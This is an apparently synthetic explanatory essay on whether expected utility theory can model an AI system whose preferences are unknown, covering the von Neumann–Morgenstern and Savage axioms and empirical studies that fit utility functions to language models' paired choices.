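# Can Expected Utility Theory Model an AI System Whose Preferences Are Unknown?

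## What expected utility theory assumes about preferences

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice between options whose results are uncertain. It describes an agent using utilities, which measure how much the agent values each possible outcome, and probabilities, which measure how likely each outcome is. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses the option for which this average is highest. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with people and firms in mind, but the mathematics isn't limited to them, and researchers now also apply it to trained AI systems.

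Expected utility theory starts from preferences rather than numbers. Its central results, the representation theorems, are proofs that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity. Starting from preferences matters for a trained AI system, because its developers never wrote its preferences down and may have little idea what they are. Anyone who wants to use the model has to know what the axioms require before asking whether a given system's preferences satisfy them.

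### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

Suppose an assistant can either debug a program (A), debug the same program and receive a small bonus (A+), or translate a document (B). The bonus can be anything the assistant favours, such as extra computing time. For comparison, there is also a clearly bad outcome in which the session ends with no job done (W).

A ≽ B means that the assistant weakly prefers A to B, or ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the preference is strict, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the assistant is indifferent, written A ~ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that many economists identify preference with choice or the disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains choice. The philosopher Adam Bales, writing about advanced AI, uses the choice-based reading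 because he wants to predict what a system will do, and he can do that without deciding whether it has a mind.

A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The expression pA + (1−p)B stands for a lottery with probability p of A and probability 1−p of B. In the version that Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, applies to AI systems, the axioms for preferences over lotteries are these:

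1. Completeness. For any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The assistant either ranks debugging against translating or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Continuity. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Suppose A+ ≻ B ≻ W. Then a high enough chance of A+ will draw the assistant away from a certain translation job, and a low enough chance will not.
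4. Independence. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. If the assistant prefers debugging to translating, it also prefers a 60% chance of debugging to a 60% chance of translating, provided the other 40% brings the same thing in both cases.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theorem its name. For a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

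X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where EU(X) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes of lottery X and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities.

Each of the axioms can be disputed. Completeness seems plausible when the options are similar, such as two investment portfolios, but much less so when they are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Philosophers often defend transitivity with money pumps, which are series of trades that each fit the agent's preferences but together leave it with something worse than it could have kept. However, competent groups do violate transitivity. Bales describes a company board of three that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences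 form a cycle, even though each member's own ranking can be consistent. An AI system that chooses using several competing internal criteria could also have cyclic preferences, though whether any given system does has to be tested by experiment.

Continuity rules out absolute prohibitions. If developers train the assistant never to accept any chance of deleting a user's files, its preferences violate the axiom, because no probability of deletion is low enough to make the gamble acceptable. Some people feel the same about risking their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

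The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. An organiser draws one ticket out of a hundred. In the first choice, option L1 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest, while L2 pays $2,400 on every ticket. In the second, L3 pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and nothing otherwise, while L4 pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and nothing otherwise. Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, but no utility function allows both preferences. In each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so they can be ignored. Preferring L2 to L1 then means that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and preferring L3 to L4 means the reverse. People who make these choices often stand by them after someone shows them the conflict, so an AI system trained on human text might well make them too, and an observer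 could then not fit any u to the results.

### Measuring utility with lotteries

If the assistant's preferences over sure outcomes are complete and transitive, numbers can record the ranking but nothing else. For A+, A, B and W, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 work as well as 100, 2, 1 and 0. Averages of these numbers are meaningless because they depend on which scale is used. A coin flip between A+ and W averages 1.5 on the first scale, which is below A, and 50 on the second, which is above it.

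Choices involving lotteries show how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, which a ranking alone does not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* compares the state of utility theory with the early study of heat, when people could feel that one body was warmer than another but could not express by how much. Their solution was to let the agent compare certain outcomes with lotteries. For example, a person might prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk. If they choose a cup of coffee over a glass that has equal chances of holding tea or milk, this suggests that they prefer coffee to milk more strongly than they prefer tea to coffee.

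Using every probability instead of just one half turns the comparison into a measurement. Set u(A+) = 1 for the best outcome and u(W) = 0 for the worst. Then offer the assistant a choice between B for certain and a lottery with probability p of A+ and 1−p of W. When p is near 1 it takes the lottery, and when p is near 0 it takes the translation job. Somewhere in between it switches. Suppose it is indifferent at p = 0.7. Then

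u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The switching point is easy to find if the answers are free of noise. The first question sets p at 0.5, and each answer shows whether the switching point is higher or lower, which halves the remaining interval. After seven questions the interval is 1/128 wide, less than one percentage point.

Suppose the same procedure gives u(A) = 0.95. The observer can predict choices that the assistant has never faced. A lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of W has expected utility 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the assistant should choose it over getting B for certain. If the chance of A drops to 70%, the expected utility is 0.665 and the assistant should choose B. If it chooses differently, either the measurement was inaccurate or its preferences violate one of the axioms.

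The same numbers show why the theorem holds. Consider a lottery with equal chances of A and B. The assistant finds A exactly as good as a 95% chance of A+ (with W otherwise), and B exactly as good as a 70% chance. Independence permits the observer to replace A and B inside the lottery with these equivalents without changing how good the whole is. The result is a two-stage gamble, and multiplying through gives an overall chance of A+ of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825. Any lottery over these outcomes reduces in this way to a single chance of the best one, and the assistant prefers a larger chance to a smaller one. That chance is the expected utility. Continuity guarantees that an equivalent exists for each outcome, and completeness and transitivity guarantee that every comparison in the chain has an answer and that the answers fit together. (The argument also assumes that the assistant cares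 only about the final probabilities, and not about how many stages the gamble has.)

The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. Had the observer given W a utility of 5 and A+ a utility of 15, B would be 12 and A would be 14.5. In general, if u represents the preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. So a statement such as "translation is 70% as good as the best outcome" has no meaning, because on the second scale the figure would be 80%. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they are the same on both scales, where the step from W up to B is seven thirds the size of the step from B up to A+. If two systems each have a utility of 0.7 for the translation job, it does not follow that they want it equally badly, because each scale has its own unit.

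### Savage's acts and states

The lotteries so far had known probabilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern intended. They treated probability as long-run frequency, although they remarked in a note that a theory could introduce preference and probability together. An AI assistant is rarely given such probabilities. For example, nobody tells it how likely it is that the bug is in the file the user sent. Following Frank Knight, economists use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are given and "uncertainty" for cases where the agent must rely on its own beliefs.

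The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to uncertainty in 1954, building on an idea that Frank Ramsey had sketched in the 1920s. Savage distinguished states of the world, which the agent cannot control and may be unsure about, from outcomes, which are what it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For the assistant, two acts might look like this:

| Act | Bug is in the file | Bug is elsewhere |
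|---|---|---|
| Accept the debugging job | A | W |
| Accept the translation job | B | B |

With the utilities measured earlier, accepting the debugging job is worth 0.95 times the probability that the bug is in the file, and the translation job is worth 0.70. An assistant that picks debugging therefore behaves as though that probability were above about 74%, which is evidence about its beliefs.

Savage's method does not require utilities beforehand. Offer the assistant a choice between getting A+ if the bug is in the file (and W if not) and getting A+ if the bug is elsewhere (and W if not). The prize is the same in both, so a preference for the first shows that the assistant considers the file the likelier place. Savage went so far as to define "more likely" by preferences like these. With enough such comparisons, over states that divide finely enough, they settle on one probability for every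 event. His theorem then yields both sets of numbers at once. If the agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, there is a unique probability function P, and a utility function u unique up to scale and zero point, such that the agent prefers acts with higher values of

U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …,

where f(s) is the outcome that act f yields in state s.

Savage's axioms again include completeness and transitivity, along with two others that an AI system could easily break. One is the sure-thing principle, under which the preference between two acts doesn't depend on states where they have the same outcome. Suppose act f gives A and act g gives B if the user is online, and both give W if the user is offline. If the assistant prefers f to g, it must still prefer f when the observer replaces W with A+ in both acts. This principle is the counterpart, for acts, of independence.

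State-independence (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it state neutrality) requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way whatever the state. Suppose the bonus in A+ is extra computing time, which is useful only when the program is long. The assistant might then prefer to stake A+ on "the program is long" even if it thinks a short program is more likely. An observer who inferred from this bet that the assistant expects a long program would be wrong. The usual fix is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "extra time with a long program" and "extra time with a short program" count as two outcomes.

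The theory also requires an agent to have a great many preferences. Acts include every possible assignment of outcomes to states, so just four outcomes and three states give 64 acts and 2,016 pairs to compare. Completeness requires preferences even about acts that are impossible to perform, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an act that yields "miserable wet stroll" whether or not it rains.

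Savage's method starts from a list of states and outcomes. Under deep uncertainty, the agent lacks definite probabilities or even a full list of what might happen. An AI assistant working on unfamiliar software may have no list of the ways its changes could go wrong, so nobody can draw up the table of acts. Savage meant his theory for "small worlds". Daniel Ellsberg's bets also show that people can violate the sure-thing principle just because some odds are unknown.

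### Maximising "as if"

Bales distinguishes two claims that "expected utility maximiser" can express. The first is that a system has an explicit utility function and explicit probabilities, calculates the expected utility of each available act and chooses the act with the highest. The second is that the system acts as if it did this. The representation theorems support only the second claim. They prove that some function u matches the preferences, but not that anything inside the agent corresponds to u. The assistant could match the values 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0 in every choice it makes without storing those numbers anywhere in its network or being able to report them.

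How much this matters depends on what one takes utility to be. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, the philosopher Wedgwood distinguishes two views. Formalists think a utility function only redescribes a ranking, so having one amounts to having preferences that satisfy the axioms. Realists think the strength of an agent's preference is a real psychological fact, and that the theorem is only a reason to think numbers can measure it. Wedgwood also distinguishes coherence axioms from structure axioms. Coherence axioms, such as transitivity and independence, follow from the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. Structure axioms, such as completeness, do not, but the proof needs them to hold over an infinite set of options.

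Cyclic strict preferences count against the model on both the formalist and the realist view, but a missing comparison between two options rules it out only on the formalist view. A realist can reply that the system still has strengths of preference, even though the theorem cannot be used to prove it. For a trained network, that reply needs some evidence about the network's inner workings, because its choices alone would look the same on both views.

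The "as if" claim still implies something about a system's abilities. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed set of states quickly requires more computation than any machine can do. Bales reports an argument from cognitive science that a system whose choices always match the calculation must have solved the same problem in some other way, and so faces the same limit. He does not think the argument is decisive, because a system could use a coarse description of the world or could come close to maximising without fully doing so. But the argument is a good reason to expect that the theory will, at best, approximately fit a system's choices.

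### Why the outcomes have to be fixed first

More seriously, the "as if" claim is true of any behaviour unless we limit what counts as an outcome. Suppose the assistant chooses debugging over translating on Monday, does the reverse on Tuesday, and on Wednesday gives up its bonus to swap one job for the other and back again. Call this history h. Let u(h) = 1, and let every other history have utility 0. Every action the assistant took was then necessary to reach the only outcome with any utility, so it maximised utility. The same construction works for any other behaviour, and it doesn't predict what the assistant will do on Thursday.

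Any history of behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. This point comes up often in discussions of AI risk, including in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, with a utility of 1 for making whatever twitch it in fact makes in each situation. The creature maximises expected utility, but nobody would say that it is pursuing anything.

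The theorems still hold, but they take the set of outcomes as given, and whether preferences violate the axioms can depend on how we choose that set. Bales describes a trader who gives an apple and a penny for a banana, then the banana and a penny for a carrot, then the carrot and a penny for an apple. These trades violate transitivity if the outcomes are "apple", "banana" and "carrot", but not if they are "apple at time 1", "banana at time 2" and so on, because the trader's tastes can then depend on the time.

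Some redescriptions are reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome holds that if the context of a choice changes how the agent sees an option, the option's description should reflect that. An assistant could prefer both debugging and translating short documents to translating long ones, and an observer who called both translation jobs "B" would see a contradiction where there was none. But it is a mistake to add such detail after seeing the choices, only to save the model. A test has to begin with a list of outcomes and of the differences that count. For the assistant, the list might contain A, A+, B and W, always with the same program and the same document, while the day of the week, the wording of the request and the order of the options do not count. With that list in place, the observer can't explain away the reversal between Monday and Tuesday by redescribing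 the options. The reversal is then evidence that may show the model is wrong, though it may also come from noise or a change of preferences.

An observer also has to limit the probabilities they attribute to the assistant. Suppose the assistant picks B over A+, although its measured utility for A+ is higher. An observer who can attribute any beliefs to it could explain the choice by supposing it was sure the debugging would fail. Bales notes that the model is uninformative if the probabilities are left open, even when the utilities are constrained. Stating the odds in the question helps if the system takes them at face value. Otherwise, the observer has to assume something about its beliefs, for example that they roughly track the evidence.

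If all this is fixed in advance, the observer can get predictions from the model only by already knowing something about what the system might care about. Bales suggests drawing on the training methods in use and on the idea that successful agents probably have fairly simple utility functions. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turned a related approach into a measurement. They compared ways of generating a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. One way is to pick a policy at random. Another is to draw a reward function at random and take a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. A stricter version allows reward in only a few places. A policy scores as more goal-directed the more probable it is under the stricter method relative to the looser one. A reward function invented to fit one odd policy may still exist, but random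 draws will seldom produce it, so it adds little to the score.

Xu and Rivera's classifiers could tell the kinds of policy apart in randomly generated toy problems with ten states and four actions. The clearest sign was how often a policy stayed in the same state. They also tested the idea on a language model, Llama 2, where the classifier used the network's internal activity to predict whether fine-tuning had used feedback on a few tokens of text or on all of them. This falls far short of showing that the model prefers one task to another. The toy results do show that "acts as if it had a goal" can be a meaningful claim, as long as the permitted goals are specified first.

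### Three meanings of "unknown"

People who call an AI system's preferences unknown may mean that no observer has measured them, that the system itself does not know them, or that it has no settled preferences. The axioms of expected utility theory apply differently in each case.

Suppose first that the assistant has a definite ranking that nobody has recorded. Its preferences may satisfy all the axioms, and the observer can fill the gaps in their knowledge by asking more questions. An observer who knows only that A+ ≻ B ≻ W can put u(B) anywhere between 0 and 1, and each further choice between B and a lottery narrows the range. A single cycle of strict preferences over the agreed outcomes would show that the axioms fail, but no finite number of questions can prove that they hold, because the axioms cover infinitely many lotteries.

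The axioms do not require the assistant to know its own preferences. Its choices could agree exactly with u(B) = 0.7 even if it wrongly told a user that translation was its favourite job, and the model would still fit those choices. The theory is harder to apply if the assistant acts on its doubts, for example by trying a page of translation before it commits itself. It then has utility uncertainty, meaning that it treats its own utility function as something it might be wrong about. In Savage's terms, "I value translation more" and "I value debugging more" become two states of the world, and the ranking of A and B changes from one to the other, which state-independence forbids. The modeller can often solve this by redescribing the outcomes, say as "doing the job I turn out to value", but the theorem does not apply until that is done.

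If there is no settled fact about how the assistant compares A and B, completeness itself fails. The assistant prefers A+ to A, but it has no preference between A and B and isn't indifferent between them either. This is a preference gap, and further questioning can't reveal a preference that doesn't exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called completeness a hypothesis, allowed that it might be more realistic to drop it, and said that whether people and organisations really have gaps is "a question of fact". Yet in a footnote on measurement, they treated a person who "cannot state a preference either way" as someone who finds the two options equal. This is safe if completeness holds, but if it fails, the procedure assigns an exact number to a comparison that the agent has never made.

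Forced choices also hide the gap in the assistant's preferences. If preference just means choice, and the assistant must always pick one job, then it satisfies completeness automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so we learn nothing about the assistant from the fact that it satisfies the axiom. If preference is instead a kind of judgement, many philosophers do not think that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill in its gaps without violating the other axioms. With u(A) = 0.95, for example, the assistant could settle on u(B) = 0.7, which ranks translation below debugging, or on u(B) = 0.97, which ranks translation above plain debugging but below debugging with the bonus. An observer who fits one utility function to the assistant's forced choices fills in the gap on its behalf. A representation that allows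 for gaps would keep both functions, and count B as better than A only if every function in the set ranked B higher.

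## Collecting a model's choices and fitting a utility function

Suppose the assistant has a settled ranking of debugging, translating and its other options, but nobody has recorded it. The lottery procedure could measure its utilities if its answers were free of noise, but a language model's answers rarely are. The assistant may pick whichever task the question lists first, or answer the same question differently on two occasions. Because the procedure halves an interval at every step, one mistaken answer confines all the later questions to the wrong half. Researchers therefore ask many simple questions, count the answers and fit utilities to the counts.

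### From paired questions to utilities

Once the list of outcomes is fixed, the observer can ask the model to choose between them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models two short descriptions, labelled A and B, and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models could answer only with a letter. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the results. Most later work on the subject starts from their method.

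Each pair has to be asked in both orders because a model may favor one position. Suppose the assistant picks debugging in 90 of 100 questions that list it first, but in only 56 of 100 that list it second. Pooling the two orders gives 73%. An assistant that always picked the first option would score 50% on every pair, so its habit would not be mistaken for a preference. Asking in several wordings guards against other surface features in the same way. If "fix this bug" and "debug this program" get very different rates, those rates depend heavily on the phrasing and are weak evidence of how much the assistant prefers the task.

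To turn rates into utilities, the observer needs an assumption about the noise. A random utility model assumes that each option has a fixed utility, that chance adds something to it or takes something away each time, and that the system picks whichever option then stands higher. In the logistic version,

P(debugging chosen over translating) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(debugging) − u(translating))).

Equal utilities give a choice rate of 50%. For a choice rate p, the utility gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a rate of 73% means a gap of ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%.

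Suppose the observer adds a third job, summarising a report, and the assistant picks translating over summarising 62% of the time, which is a utility gap of 0.49. With summarising set at 0, translating is at 0.49 and debugging at 1.48. The observer has not yet asked the assistant to choose between debugging and summarising, but the gap of 1.48 predicts that it will pick debugging a little over 81% of the time. If it then picks debugging in about 80 of 100 questions, that is evidence for the fitted utilities, because a very different rate would have counted against them.

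Suppose instead that the assistant picks summarising over debugging 60% of the time. The three majorities now form a cycle. If the observer fits all three pairs together, the utilities that make the answers most probable give rates of 58% for debugging over translating (the actual rate was 73%), 47% for translating over summarising (actually 62%) and 55% for debugging over summarising (actually 40%). The fitted utilities put the wrong task ahead in two of the three pairs, and no three utilities could reproduce the cycle.

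A sample of 100 answers also leaves considerable uncertainty. If the answers are independent, 73 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 82%, which puts the utility gap between roughly 0.6 and 1.5.

These utilities do not have the same unit as those from the lottery procedure, because here the noise supplies the unit. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, in which the noise follows a bell curve and each option has its own average utility μ and variance σ²:

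P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If both variances are 1, a rate of 73% corresponds to a gap of 0.87. Separate variances let the observer record that a model answers erratically about some options and steadily about others.

With a language model, an observer can also see where much of the noise comes from. The model generates text in small units called tokens, and for each possible next token it computes a score, called a logit. A setting called temperature, written τ, determines how closely the choice follows the scores:

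P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

When a model answers with a single letter, the odds of A against B depend only on the gap between their logits divided by the temperature. If A's logit is higher by 1, the model chooses A over B 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this rule is exactly a random utility model with the logits as the utilities. If the model's weights are public, an observer can read the gap directly instead of estimating it by counting answers.

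This equivalence holds for every model that picks tokens by the rule, even one whose answers are inconsistent with each other, so it cannot establish that a model has preferences. To establish that, we need experiments that check whether an option keeps the same utility when its position in the question changes or it is compared with a different option.

### How well the fits turn out

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they began by asking about a random selection. They fitted utilities to the answers, then asked about pairs whose utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They repeated this several times and tested the fitted utilities against the models' preferences.

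The utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also drew random triples of outcomes and looked for cycles in the models' preferences. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples produced a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Simple linear predictors trained on the models' internal activity also recovered the utilities more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow.

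Their evidence on completeness is weaker. They measured how confidently each model chose and found that larger models were more decisive and more consistent across versions of a question. They interpreted this as a form of emerging completeness, but forced choices can hide gaps in a model's preferences even when the model chooses decisively.

They did test whether the utility of a lottery matches the average utility of its outcomes. They added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the list of options, fitted a utility to each, and compared it with that average. If the best outcome has a fitted utility of 2 and the worst −2, an even chance of the two should have a utility of 0. This is a demanding test because the noise in the model's choices set the unit of utility, and nothing in the fitting forces the numbers to average correctly. The discrepancy shrank as models became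 more capable, including when the description left the probabilities unstated, as with an election that any of several candidates might win.

The study drew the most attention for what the models seemed to value. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about saving different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, for each country, where N is the number of lives. From these curves, they calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

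That ratio depends heavily on how much the number of lives affects the model's choices. Suppose that, in logistic units, doubling the number of lives adds only 0.3 to the utility, and that two countries differ by 1, which means a 73% choice rate when the numbers are equal. The exchange rate is then ten to one. A moderate lean towards one country becomes a large ratio if the model is nearly indifferent between saving ten people and saving twenty. The lean may be real and worth correcting, but "ten lives for one" can suggest a much stronger preference than the model's choices show.

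### Testing the axioms separately

A single accuracy figure does not show which axiom a model violates. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence separately, and scored each model by the proportion of its decisions that complied. Some questions state a clear goal, while others leave the goal open and test only whether the answers are consistent with each other. Models that wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering complied more often than models that answered at once, across model families and sizes. The models without reasoning often failed even the basic requirements, and Tak and colleagues considered them too unreliable, so they estimated utilities only for the reasoning models.

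A questionnaire on completeness can detect a model that refuses to compare two options or reverses its choice when the question is reworded. But a consistent answer doesn't establish that the model has a preference. If a model always settles hard comparisons by choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, its preferences will appear complete.

How we should interpret the scores depends on why reasoning helps. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, a reasoning model can work out that the gamble is worth $10 on average and take it. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Tak and colleagues studied closely, switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payout became larger, and its fitted utility for money was close to a straight line. Always taking the larger average satisfies all four axioms. But following that rule requires only arithmetic,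 and it doesn't help a model choose between debugging and translating, where there are no dollar amounts to multiply.

The same model almost completely stopped gambling when a prompt told it to feel fear. Such prompts changed its preferences a great deal but only modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms. So a model can be fairly coherent within one context and have different preferences in the next, and an observer who fits a utility function has to specify the context the function applies to.

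Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The instructions didn't tell the models what attitude to take to risk. The models did best at ranking the portfolios. They almost never chose one with both a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation, their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they responded smoothly to small changes in return or risk. The completeness index, however, is the probability that a model answers with one of the letters offered, so it measures how reliably the model follows the answer format.

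The models did worst when something irrelevant changed. Moving a portfolio to another position could alter its apparent value. So could adding a third, plainly inferior portfolio, which violates a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. Under the logistic model, the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. If the assistant favours debugging over translating by 73 to 27, adding a tedious version of the translation job as a third option should not change those odds. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, adding an inferior option changed the strength of a preference but mostly preserved the ranking, so it affected actual choices only when two options were nearly equal.

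Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-token answer, and all twelve models they tested were averse to risk, some much more than others. Tak and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason first, and it was close to risk-neutral. Differences between the models and the tasks may explain part of this contrast, but reasoning before answering may also matter. An observer who wants to predict a deployed assistant's choices should therefore question it in the mode in which it will be used.

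### Cycles among slightly altered options

Random triples from a list of 500 outcomes are an easy test of transitivity because most contain outcomes that differ greatly in value, such as a free kayak and an asteroid strike. Even a model with only a rough ranking will seldom produce a cycle among them. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made the test harder by using options that differ only a little. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time. They kept 100 of these seven-outcome sets after people and a second model checked them.

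*Incoherent Values?*, on the MINT laboratory's website, shows one ladder that begins with a person feeling faint contentment for ten minutes. The middle step is ten minutes of ordinary happiness, and the top step is the most intense happiness of the person's life.

When models compare the steps with each other, they agree with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, asking about each pair 20 times. The chance of choosing the ladder option should never fall as the option improves. One model, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, chose between steps on the happiness ladder and saving an alligator from death. It chose happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. If a model prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to step 4, its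 preferences form a cycle.

Each of the 16 model configurations produced 3,000 such curves. On average, only 59.5% of a configuration's curves never fell. This share ranged from 10.1% for a base model, which hasn't had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on.

The other 40% of comparisons don't necessarily contain cycles. If the choice rate falls from 90% to 80%, the curve no longer rises throughout, but the model still prefers both versions to the alternative. There is a cycle only if the rate drops from above 50% to below it. Chance can also produce dips. With 20 independent answers per step, a true rise from 50% to 55% would look like a fall about a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models were decisive, with rates mostly near 0% or 100%, which suggests that many of the dips are real reversals.

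The score can also overstate a model's coherence, because a flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 had the best score, but its curves were notably flat on average. With reasoning on, it had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically reliable upward trend, at 58%. Part of its apparent coherence may come from ignoring the differences between steps whenever an outside option is present.

Ajayi and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale. Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 give the clearest comparison:

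| Model | Unbroken curves, reasoning off | Unbroken curves, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The mid-sized model scores highest in both columns, and the smallest model with reasoning outscores the largest without it. Reasoning also slightly raised the scores of Opus 4.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%, so it doesn't reliably help. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

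Both sets of results can be right. Position on the ladder helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had left out of the fit, even for models with many broken curves, so the models follow a rough order. More capable models seem to rank very different outcomes better, while finer distinctions stay unreliable at every model size. A utility function is therefore likely to be more useful when the options are far apart. A model that ranks curing a disease above receiving a kayak may still be inconsistent about two similar ways of fixing a bug.

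### Strength of preference

Expected utility theory requires strengths of preference as well as a ranking, and numerical questions test these strengths directly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked what dollar amounts the user would accept. The answers are estimates of somebody else's preferences, so they are weak evidence of what the model itself prefers. But they show whether one utility function can summarise a model's answers when it acts as an adviser or a shopping agent.

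Ford and colleagues asked the model for the most that the user would pay for a single item, such as a flight. They also gave it two flights with their prices and asked how much the second flight's price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. The answers to the two questions should agree. Suppose the model's answers to the first question are $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and $500 for flight Y, which costs $350. X then leaves the user $100 better off and Y $150, so Y's price would have to rise by $50 to make the user indifferent. If the model answers $20 to the second question, that is $30 less than its first answers imply.

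They also compared direct answers with indirect ones. The difference in dollar value from flight X to flight Y should equal the difference from X to a third flight plus the difference from that flight to Y. They repeated the questions to average out the random part of the answers, then used a statistical test to check whether any assignment of dollar values to the items could account for what remained. Large inconsistencies persisted for flights, apartments and hotels, particularly between direct and indirect answers.

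The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same whichever item the user buys. Without that assumption, the two forms would not have to agree exactly, and people would probably fail such a test too. But a developer who feeds the numbers into an optimiser makes the same assumption. The optimiser's recommendation could then depend on which form of question the developer used, even if the model's ranking of the items is transitive. Buchanan and Foster found something similar with portfolios, where the order of the options was more stable than the distance between them.

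### Whether favoured outcomes work as incentives

Other things being equal, an agent that prefers one outcome to another should also prefer acts that make the preferred outcome more likely. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examines whether the preferences that models reveal in paired choices affect their work in this way.

They first repeated the standard procedure with seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and policies. In the first three domains, the questions were about saving the lives of members of a given religion, species or nationality. The Thurstonian fits predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the worst of the 28 fits reached 0.889. By this measure, every model had a clear ranking.

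The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman took that outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking for one version of the prompt and from the bottom third for the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

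The judges preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The favoured outcome did not reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the models wrote just as well when offered no outcome.

When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models therefore had room to improve, and the judges could detect the difference. This counts against the simplest explanation of the null result, that the models always do their best. Expected utility theory would predict the null result for an agent with no reason to save effort, because that agent would write as well as it could for either outcome.

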